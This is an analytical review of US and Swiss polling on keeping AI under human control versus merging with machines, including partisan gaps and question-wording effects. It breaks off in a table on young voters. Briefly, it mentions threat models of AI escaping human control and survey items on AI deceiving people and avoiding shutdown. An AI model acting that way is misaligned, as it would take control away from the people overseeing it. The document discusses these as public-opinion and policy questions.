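# Public opinion on keeping AI under human control or merging with machines, and how far it crosses party lines

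## The two futures and how surveys ask about them

Surveys on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) touch on two ways people and machines might live together. In one, AI stays a tool that serves purposes people set and has no authority of its own. In the other, people join their bodies or minds to machines, at first with brain implants and perhaps one day by copying a mind into a computer. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where a further question is whether Democrats and Republicans want the same future.

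Pollsters have mostly asked about the two futures separately, in different surveys with different respondents. They are not known to have asked people to choose between the two. Any comparison therefore combines two sets of evidence, and this requires care because the two ideas are less opposed than they look.

### AI as a tool

Human control means that people decide what an AI system may do, and can overrule it or switch it off. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues at length for this future in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. A system that lacks one of these can still be a tool, though one with two of them needs careful management. AlphaGo,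 the program that beat the best human Go players, is superhuman at Go but does nothing else. Aguirre would forbid systems that have all three, and above all superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at nearly all mental tasks.

In his view, being able to switch an AI system off is not enough to control it. People must also take a central part in what it does and make the key decisions. When a system acts on its own, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, by which he means they must give a probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

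Aguirre argues that competition and speed would keep people from staying in control of AGI. A chief executive whose rivals take advice from AGI will have to take it too, and the advice will be good so consistently that the executive will end up just approving it. With superintelligence, the executive would be like a boss whose whole staff works a hundred times faster than he does, at a level he cannot follow. Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control in this case "approaches a mathematical fact", though he concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than pure mathematics would demand. He wants legal caps on the computing power that developers may use, strict liability for the makers of the most dangerous systems, and licences that depend on evidence of safety. He thinks humanity could go further later, with better science and after a global discussion.

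The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens its principles with the same demand for control, including the power to override and shut down AI systems. It also warns of an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity.

### Merger, from implants to uploads

Merger is best thought of as a scale, with medical implants at the low end. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive a brain implant from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded. A robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex. They read the electrical activity of nearby neurons, which lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, Vance calls him the closest thing there is to a cyborg.

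By November 2026, Neuralink had reported more than 30 participants and announced that US regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. It gives people another way to work a computer but does not cure paralysis or restore movement.

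The next step is implants for healthy people. These would be enhancement, which gives a person abilities beyond the normal range, rather than therapy, which restores a lost ability. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described researchers' hopes of using such implants for communication or for a very efficient link between a brain and an electronic device, and said these uses were far in the future.

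A further step is a hybrid of human and machine intelligence, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, he expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s and connect its top layer wirelessly to digital neurons in the cloud. He forecasts that this will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *The Future Brain*, he said the non-biological part of people's intelligence would come to predominate.

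At the far end of this scale, a person's mind would run on a computer with no biological brain, which is called "mind uploading". People who favour moving along the scale hold a view called transhumanism, that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*, trace the word to Julian Huxley in 1957. They describe a central claim of the movement as "morphological freedom", a person's right to alter their own body as long as nobody else is harmed. They also note, from earlier research, that the public is generally unaware of transhumanism. Many respondents would guess if a poll used the word without explaining it, so questions that describe a particular technology are more useful.

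A person may support an implant for a paralysed patient but reject mind uploading. A single percentage "for merger" therefore means little unless we know which form of merger the question described.

Some advocates also use "merge" much more loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* in 2017 that the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds steer what people do and feel. He even allowed a version in which people "just become really close friends with a chatbot". Musk has likewise described phones and computers as an extra layer of the mind. By this definition, nearly every adult has started to merge, and the rest can seem a matter of time. But using a phone is little evidence of willingness to have an implant, because a phone can be put away and an implant requires surgery.

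### Why some people want to merge

Kurzweil's reasons for merging are mostly hopeful. He thinks it will make people smarter, funnier and more creative, and that AI is not an "alien invasion" because it grows out of human culture, as tools have since the first stick. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), an interviewer asked him how to avoid losing control of AI. He talked about guidelines and companies' fear of liability, but did not offer merging as the safeguard.

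Musk sees merging with machines as a safeguard, or at least part of one. At a summit in Dubai in 2017, he argued that people risk irrelevance because they communicate so slowly, at about ten bits per second by speech or typing, against a trillion for computers. Dezeen quoted him as saying that a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". In Axios' 2018 interview *Elon Musk*, he warned that a more intelligent machine could do to humans what humans did to the other great apes, which they pushed into small corners of the world. He also argued that symbiosis with AI would stop governments and large corporations from holding a monopoly on digital intelligence.

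Altman argued that if two species both want to be dominant, they will fight, so it would be better for people and AI to be on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and thought the alternative might be for humans to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) He came back to the idea in 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). Yet in May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) took this as an attempt to calm the public and contrasted it with the 2017 essay. The two statements can be reconciled, since a brain implant could count as a tool that augments people, so calling AI a tool doesn't by itself rule out a merge.

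### Why the two futures are not opposites

Keeping AI under human control concerns who decides what AI may do, while merging with machines concerns what people may become. These are separate questions, so a person can support both, only one, or neither.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, defends one of the less obvious views. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, sympathises with enhancement and argues that public policy must keep emerging technology safe and share out its benefits. In a survey of his own institute's audience, about a quarter of respondents supported transhumanism but not "singularitarianism", which he ties to belief in a coming abrupt transformation. Because the respondents were readers of a transhumanist website, the survey cannot show how common any such view is in the wider public, but it does show that people can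 want to go beyond human biology without wanting to leave everything to a superintelligence.

*Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, presents the reverse combination, merger with few limits on AI. It argues that strict limits would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

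Probably far more people want neither merger nor strict limits, and find chatbots useful but would never consider an implant. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported in 2026 that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Around four in ten in each party did not choose strict regulation, and there is no reason to count them as supporters of merger.

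Musk and Aguirre disagree mainly about whether merging would preserve human control. Musk proposes a faster connection between people and AI, but Aguirre worries that people could not understand what the AI was doing, and a faster connection does not help a slow mind follow a fast one. Perhaps the machine half of a hybrid could keep up, but if that half predominates, as Kurzweil expects, it is no longer clear that "human control" describes the result. Aguirre lists human upgrades and mind uploads among the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, and calls them double-edged. He expects that they would be so hard to manage that people would have to leave the job to AI, giving away the control that merging was supposed to protect. Musk's argument therefore depends on the human part of the hybrid staying in charge, which faster communication alone does not ensure.

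### How the polls work

The surveys differ first in how they find people. A probability panel recruits its members at random from the whole population. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, and the pollster weights their answers so the sample resembles the population. If young men make up 5% of the sample and 10% of the population, each young man's answers count double. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) survey, for instance, reached 1,004 likely voters over web panels in two days. The pollsters weighted the responses by gender, race, education, year of birth, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents passed attention checks.

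Weighting can correct only the imbalances that pollsters have measured. People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which matters more for a question about brain chips than for one about taxes. A sample of likely voters also leaves out the many adults who do not vote.

The margin of error covers only chance error. At the usual 95% level it is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. Weighting widens the margin because some people's answers count more than others'. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, which surveyed 1,320 adults in the summer of 2026, would have a margin of 2.7 points as a simple random sample. Its design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance, is 1.67. This raises the margin to about 3.5 points, the same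 as for a simple random sample of about 790 people. By the same calculation, the Future of Life Institute's margin of 4.7 points corresponds to a random sample of about 435. For an opt-in panel, the formula assumes that the sample behaves like a random one, which is in doubt.

Party comparisons are even less precise, since each party is only part of the sample. A February AP-NORC (2026) poll of 1,133 adults had a margin of error of 4.0 percentage points overall, but 6.1 for Democrats and 6.4 for Republicans. The party gap, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer, therefore has a margin of √(6.1² + 6.4²), or nearly 9 points. If about 85% of each party gave the same answer, that margin would fall to about 6. A poll of this size can easily establish cross-party agreement, meaning that majorities of both parties give the same answer, but it cannot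 show that the parties do not differ.

The measured gap between the parties also depends on who counts as a Democrat or a Republican. American pollsters commonly ask people who call themselves independents whether they lean towards one of the parties. AP-NORC counts these "leaners" with the party they lean to, which leaves 214 people in its group of independents and others. Leaving leaners out makes the party groups smaller and usually more committed, which often widens the gap. Two polls that treat leaners differently can therefore report different gaps even when public opinion is the same.

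Results also depend on the form of the question. A paired-statement question shows two opposing statements and asks which is closer to the respondent's view. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used forced choices for most of its policy questions, setting each option beside its strongest objection. This is a harder test than asking people whether they agree with a single statement, since some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. Across eight wordings of a question on federal oversight of advanced AI, support ranged from 59% to 78%. For its questions on human control, such as whether powerful systems need an off switch, the institute used the easier agree-or-disagree form. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute are both advocacy groups, and their causes can influence which questions they ask as well as how they word them.

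Without a poll on both futures, we also can't tell exactly how many people want human control and reject merging. Suppose 80% of adults in one survey want an off switch and 60% in another refuse an implant. The share who hold both views could be anywhere from 40%, if the groups overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if everyone who refuses the implant also wants the switch. Asking the same people both questions would show the actual share. A forced choice between "tool" and "merger" would be less useful because people who want both or neither couldn't say so.

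## Whether AI should stay under human control

The best single measurement of support for human control comes from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC). Between 24 and 28 September 2026, it interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel, online or by telephone, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It asked how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI, and about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans gave this answer, in similar shares.

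Respondents rated some goals lower than human control. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carried the Associated Press's account of the poll, respondents rated protecting workers about as highly as human control, and most adults also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. People who call every goal on a list very important cannot explain a gap this large. If 80% rated control highly and 50% rated innovation highly, at least 30% rated control highly and innovation lower.

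Among these goals, Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly. Despite these differences, people in both parties agree that humans should control AI.

What respondents mean by control is less clear. One may think of an off switch and another of a doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, thought of the film *Terminator*, though his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. All three could call human control very important but want quite different rules.

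### The Future of Life Institute's paired statements

In a February 2026 opt-in survey, the Future of Life Institute asked likely voters six questions, each pairing two statements. In the question on control, one statement was that AI must stay under human control, meaning that people choose which tasks to hand over, can follow what the AI does with them and are able to halt it. The statement also included a dependable off switch for powerful AI and honesty from builders about what their AI can do.

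The opposing statement was that AI should run more independently because speed and scale matter and mandatory oversight blocks useful systems, and that safety would come from strong engineering, monitoring and fast fixes. Voters preferred human control by 77% to 11%, and they preferred the institute's statement in the other five pairs by similar margins.

| Subject of the pair | Institute's position | Opposing position | Not sure |
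|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Monopolies and concentrated power | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Children and human relationships | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Personal freedom and data rights | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Companies' responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Overall vision for AI | 80% | 10% | 10% |

In the last pair, respondents chose between a future in which AI serves people and humans stay in charge, and one with fast progress, light rules and decisions made by the market. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 89% chose the first. Among Donald Trump's voters, 73% chose the first and 14% the second. The 16-point difference is probably not due to chance, but large majorities of both groups chose the same future.

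*New Poll* (2026), published by the poll's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, describes human control as "non-negotiable for most Americans", but the poll's questions do not support quite so strong a claim.

One problem is that each statement combines several claims. A voter who wants an off switch but doubts that anyone can understand what a large AI system is doing couldn't express that view by choosing between the two statements on control. The overall pair combines even more, with one statement covering human control, monopolies, children, privacy and legal liability. If voters had needed to agree with every part, this statement should have done worse than the least popular of the five single subjects, which got 69%, but it did better than all of them. Voters seem to have judged the general direction of the two statements and picked the more protective one, so the result shows their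 overall preference but shows little about their support for any particular safeguard.

The opposing statements also bundle independence for AI with light regulation and trust in the industry, so a voter who dislikes technology companies could reject them without having any view on how independent AI should be. Someone who wants AI to work alone on routine jobs under strict laws would find neither side a good fit. None of the six pairs mentions merging people with machines, so the 80% support for the institute's overall vision does not measure opposition to merging.

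The institute also campaigns for the principles it was testing. After the six pairs, it asked respondents how far they agreed with individual principles, several of them under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge". By then, attentive respondents would have known what the survey was about. 83% agreed that human operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and 3% disagreed. 85% agreed that humans should have the power to understand, limit and override AI systems.

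When the survey asked respondents to rate the principle that humanity must remain in control of AI, 83% agreed and 4% disagreed. When they had to weigh a similar principle against an argued alternative, 77% supported it and 11% opposed it. The gap gives only a rough idea of how much the easier agree-or-disagree format raised support, because the wording also changed. The AI Policy Institute found in June that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but it used the agree-or-disagree format too, so its figure should count as a high estimate.

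But AP-NORC found about the same level of support without any of these features. It asked about a single goal without arguing for it, and it recruited its sample at random and included people who do not vote. Fox News (2026), which is not an AI campaign group, asked voters in May to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, and 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest. That question was more about regulation than control, but it resembles the trade-off in the institute's pairs. So the institute's wording probably did not create the majority. It may have made the minority look smaller, since around a fifth of Fox's voters chose innovation and only a tenth of the institute's chose fast development, though the institute's "not sure" option could also explain some of that difference.

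### What people would give up for control

Respondents to AP-NORC's question could call control very important without having to accept a trade-off, such as higher prices or slower medical advances. The result therefore shows which way people lean, but not how much they would give up for control.

Support for caution about AI stayed high when some pollsters mentioned a possible downside. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, while 9% opposed it. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and racing to stay ahead of China, and about eight in ten chose developing it carefully. But these were weak tests. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, and for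 them slower development is a benefit. A harder test would ask people to give up something they want, such as a chatbot they use every day or an earlier cure for a disease.

People may also feel strongly about control and still not vote on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, a magazine. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so fewer than one in ten of those who thought it likely included AI.

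### Which people should be in control

People agree much less about which humans should control AI than about whether humans should. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Giving an off switch to a company people distrust would count as human control, but it would not ease the more common fear that people will use AI to do harm.

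*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the most detail on who people think should control AI development. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the study, which the Future of Life Institute published. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations to determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then the companies developing the technology. But the companies came first among the people who knew least about what AI can do. One in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

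The public splits when polls offer fewer options. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found voters generally divided over whether Congress should take control of AI development or the industry should monitor its own creations. Men and voters over 65 leaned towards Congress, while women and younger voters leaned towards the industry. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% favoured the United States acting independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently.

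Support for human control may therefore be broad partly because the phrase names no institution. The Future of Life Institute's results are weak evidence of this. Of its six pairs, the one on concentrated power, which said that the public should guide the big decisions and not only executives or officials, won by the smallest margin. A law requiring an off switch would have to put someone in charge of it, and some people who want the switch would object to whoever was chosen.

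### Superintelligence

Surveys on superintelligence, the kind of AI people are most likely to lose control of, mostly ask whether anyone should build it at all. In the February 2026 poll, the Future of Life Institute asked likely voters about prohibiting its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Of those voters, 69% agreed with the prohibition, 9% opposed it and 24% were not sure.

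Among the same voters, 69% strongly agreed with the principle of a shutdown mechanism, compared with 45% for the prohibition. Outright opposition rose only from 3% to 9%, so most of the lost support went to "not sure". The prohibition item did not define "superintelligence", and some people may not have known what they would be prohibiting. It also combined two conditions, so voters who think scientists should settle the matter regardless of public opinion could not say so.

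Respondents to the 2025 survey were given more information before being asked for their opinion. They read a description of "superhuman AI", the survey's name for superintelligence, with examples such as out-planning human organisations and designing better AI systems. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, and they rated a list of each. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed building it under present conditions, made up of 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would wait for proof that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

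For "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is safe. For superhuman AI, the share who said never was nearly twice as high, while the share who said not until it is safe was slightly lower. This is roughly what we would expect if people think a more capable system would be harder to control.

Two-thirds of these respondents thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and about as many thought the prospect of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to. One of the six benefits listed, "expanding human capabilities and consciousness", is close to merging with machines. It was the least popular of the six, but 53% called it a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 23% a bad one. Since 64% opposed building such AI under present conditions,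 when nobody had shown that it could be controlled, at least 17% must have opposed building it while considering this benefit a good reason to do so.

The survey's stated margin of error, 2.2 points, is slightly too small because it doesn't account for weighting. Bryson Gillette describes the respondents as randomly selected, but it reached them by text message and through a panel, which differs from how AP-NORC recruits.

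The claim that people who know more about AI want more caution is more doubtful. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on whether they could tell what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But the abilities on the test included deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down. People who already feared AI would be inclined to answer yes to both and so score higher, which means the test itself creates some of the link between knowledge and worry. Other measures of knowledge suggest the opposite. Nearly half of those who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI. But people may overrate their knowledge, and those in the industry have an interest in its growth.

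Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again a year later, with a shorter question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the survey of 1,000 registered voters, which defined superintelligent AI in similar terms. It found that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% is lower than the 64% of 2025, but this doesn't show that opposition has weakened, because the earlier figure came from adults in general and included people who would accept superhuman AI once someone had proved it safe.

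Most of these questions treat control as a matter of safety. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) argues that many people would not want a superintelligence to run things even if they knew it would do no harm. She cites a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked about 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In that survey, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. In her view, people sense that such a future would take away the influence they now have through their work and their institutions.

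If Teslo is right, proof that AI is safe would satisfy only some of the public, because the rest want control for its own sake. The survey cannot fully separate the two motives, because a respondent who reads about a pleasant world run by AI may doubt that it would stay pleasant and reject it for safety reasons. But 68% is high for a question about hopeful futures, which suggests that fear of catastrophe isn't the whole explanation.

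### Slowing AI, prohibiting it until it is safe, or banning it

In surveys from autumn 2026, Americans seem to hold incompatible views about stopping AI. The main finding of CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, was that they want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But 58% of respondents in the Blue Rose survey said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

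Much of the conflict comes from the different choices the polls offered. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for what AI companies should do. 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The button question had no option to slow down, so anyone who wanted that had to choose between stopping AI and letting it continue as before. If everyone in Quinnipiac's "stop" group would push the button, and nobody who chose the two remaining options would, about 60% of the "slow" group would have to push it for the total to reach 58%. That seems quite possible for people who already think AI is moving too fast.

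The button was almost twice as popular as Quinnipiac's version of stopping, even though it was more drastic. The button would stop AI from advancing at all, while Quinnipiac's version covered only powerful systems and lasted only until someone could evaluate their safety. The missing middle option therefore probably mattered more than how drastic the measure was. The surveys used different samples, and events between them may have changed some minds, but 28 points is a large gap to attribute to those factors.

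The 2025 survey shows the same thing within one group of respondents. 30% would never allow superhuman AI, and 64% would either never allow it or wait for proof that it is safe. When asked about advanced AI in general, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Each position includes people who would not accept the stricter one. People who want a permanent ban can support "prohibit until safe" because it stops the work today, and so can people who look forward to superintelligence but want it tested first. The two groups would disagree once scientists declared it safe. Slow development can also attract people who never want it to halt.

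The 73% figure also needs care because respondents rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked. An "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe had 64% support, so at least 37% of adults supported both a pause and slow development. Those answers are consistent if they wanted the pause to come first. The answers from people working in AI are harder to explain. They gave heavily regulated development more support than any other approach, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. Questions like these measure what people find acceptable when asked, and they can produce majorities for policies that no government could carry out together.

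Offering a neutral answer also lowers measured support. In an older survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 51% supported a pause on AI research, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. YouGov, a polling company, had found 58% to 61% in favour with other wordings. Rethink Priorities suggested that its somewhat more neutral framing might explain the difference. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every version, but the size of their majority depended on the question.

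Responses also depend on what would be stopped. Blue Rose found that 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, 13 points fewer than would push the button, even though stopping all progress is the broader measure. "None at all" excludes even a safe system in the distant future, and people who would stop AI today may not want to rule that out for good. Similarly, the 58% who opposed companies building superintelligence in the Bryson Gillette study may include some who would accept it from a government or an international laboratory.

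On this evidence, a permanent ban on superintelligence lacks majority support when people can choose something milder. Most people support a ban that would end once superintelligence is shown to be safe, and even more support slower, regulated development. It would be a mistake to cite the 58% who would push the button as support for ending AI research, or to read "slow but not stop" as meaning that people are content for companies to build superintelligence as long as they take their time.

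The conditional prohibition differs in practice from the permanent ban only if someone could meet its condition. In the Bryson Gillette study, 61% expected people to keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. People who firmly hold that view and support prohibiting superintelligence "until it can be controlled" are in practice supporting a ban with no end date, but polls count them together with people who expect scientists to solve the problem and so support only a delay.

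## Which decisions and rights people would give to AI

In July 2026, Rutgers surveyed 5,154 American adults online for its National AI Opinion Monitor, using an opt-in sample. The survey asked about hiring, lending, college admission, parole and who gets priority for a medical procedure. For each, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. Yet 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day.

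### Advice and final decisions

In the Rutgers report, 45% to 54% of respondents, depending on the decision, said AI should play no part in decisions that significantly affect human lives. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring while a person made the final call, and only 26% would allow this for parole. Many respondents were therefore stricter than Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, suggests when she says she thinks people "draw the line" at unsupervised decisions of this kind.

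People may be comfortable using AI themselves and still object to others using it. A person who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore the answer, but a job applicant can't ignore the software an employer uses to rank applicants. The employer may use it as a tool, but it already looks like a decision-maker to the applicant. About three-quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to judge people, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

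People might want to keep AI out of such decisions because it makes mistakes, so in March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked a random sample of 1,397 adults by telephone to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both (85% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans).

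Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets this result as a lack of trust in AI. But wanting both the tool and a radiologist can also be sensible, because a tool that is better on average may still miss something a radiologist would notice. The question didn't cover who should decide when the two disagree. If the radiologist decides, patients lose some of the tool's accuracy whenever she wrongly overrules it, but if the AI decides, she is only an adviser. The 81% want a person involved, but we don't know how many want that person to have the final say.

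Far fewer people ruled AI out here than in the Rutgers survey. The promise of proven accuracy probably helped. The kind of decision may also have mattered, because whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of fact, while choosing who should have an operation first involves a judgement about fairness.

Many people seem to dislike taking orders from AI even when much less is at stake than in a parole decision. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule.

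The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University survey in which more than 73% of 2,122 US adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. The demand crossed party lines, and people with the most positive views of AI shared it. Such a right is easy to support because people who prefer the machine can still use it. It is also weaker than human control, since a benefits clerk who can only read out the software's decision would satisfy it without having any power to overrule that decision.

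### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Few surveys have asked the same questions about delegating decisions to AI at different times. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) did so in Switzerland for *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveying 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. A polling firm set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the answers by education and political orientation as well.

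Respondents considered seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium
- granting a loan
- making a medical diagnosis
- choosing whom to interview for a job
- stopping a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each of seven decisions, respondents chose which of four levels of human control was best. The table shows the average across all seven, excluding the 1% to 2% who did not know.

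| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI, with a person who always checks and can intervene | 30% | 26% |
| A person, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| A person alone, without AI | 18% | 26% |

Two-thirds of the Swiss still wanted people and AI to work together in 2023, but the share who wanted no AI at all had risen by more than 7 points. Support for letting AI decide while a person checks fell by about half that much, and support for AI as an adviser hardly moved. The Swiss therefore became warier mainly of giving AI most of the authority and keeping a person as a safeguard. Aguirre's worry about the executive who ends up approving whatever AGI recommends applies to the same arrangement.

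People's answers depended heavily on the kind of decision. In 2023, about 40% wanted only people involved in high-impact decisions such as releasing a prisoner or choosing job candidates, close to the share Rutgers found in the United States in 2026. Only about 3% would let AI decide on its own to stop a therapy.

Fear of science-fiction machines probably doesn't explain these answers, because the researchers first told respondents to think of AI in use today and its obvious further developments, and to set aside systems like Skynet from the *Terminator* films. The cause of the change is less certain. The researchers surveyed people only once before ChatGPT and once after, so anything else that happened in those 17 months could have contributed, and Baumann and colleagues claim only an association. Women's acceptance of AI fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios, while men's fell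 significantly only for loans. University graduates' views stayed fairly stable, while people with less education grew more critical.

Political orientation made no detectable difference to how much human control people wanted. If we score the four options from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a person alone), the 2023 estimate implies a difference of 0.01 between the far left and the far right. Given the margin of error, the difference could be nearly 0.2 in either direction, which is more than the average rise of about 0.14 between the waves. The study therefore rules out a large political divide in Switzerland, but not a modest one.

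### Weapons

People gave somewhat inconsistent answers when polled about letting AI decide to kill in war. *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 adults in March 2026 and was conducted by Morning Consult for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In the poll, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. But when next asked whether AI weapons should ever be free to kill in war without a person making the final decision, only 57% disagreed, while 29% agreed.

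Since 75% and 29% add up to 104%, at least 4% of respondents must have agreed with both. The true overlap is probably much larger. If the same 14% were not sure on both questions, about 18% of the sample wanted human judgment over lethal force and also accepted weapons that decide alone.

Such a person could be consistent. The word "ever" invites exceptions, such as a ship's guns firing on an attacking aircraft faster than the crew could react. But anyone who wants exceptions should oppose a rule requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can take a life. Only 13% opposed that rule, and 73% supported it.

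The form of the question is a likelier explanation for the 29%. It began with "Do you believe", which calls for a yes or a no, but the answers ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Some respondents who had just agreed that humans should judge may have chosen the same answer again, thinking it expressed the same view. On three other questions in the poll, which were worded differently, 11%, 13% and 13% opposed human judgment or approval. These figures are a better guide than the 29% to how many Americans would let AI weapons decide alone.

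More people accept AI in a supporting role than accept weapons that decide alone. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 36% supported the military using AI to select targets and 51% opposed it. Support may have been higher for this use because an officer could still reject a target that AI had selected.

People who agree on the principle also differ over how to enforce it. ARI asked what the government should do if an AI company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Of those asked, 41% said the government should negotiate limits or safeguards, 28% would force the company to allow these uses or ban it from doing business in the country, and 31% were not sure.

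### Young voters who would let AI govern

One poll seems to contradict nearly all the findings above. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, announced in its *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025) that 41% of young voters would give AI sweeping government powers. Its polling partner, Rasmussen Reports, questioned 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November 2025. It asked them about three proposals: giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy, letting it determine people's rights, and giving it command of the world's largest militaries.

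Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) breaks the answers down by ideology and party. The table combines strong and moderate support.

| Support for AI control of | All | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Democrats | Republicans | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most public policy | 41% | 55% | 45% | 28% | 42% | 46% | 35% |
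| Individual and family rights | 36% | 50% | 34% | 25% | 39% | 39% | 27% |
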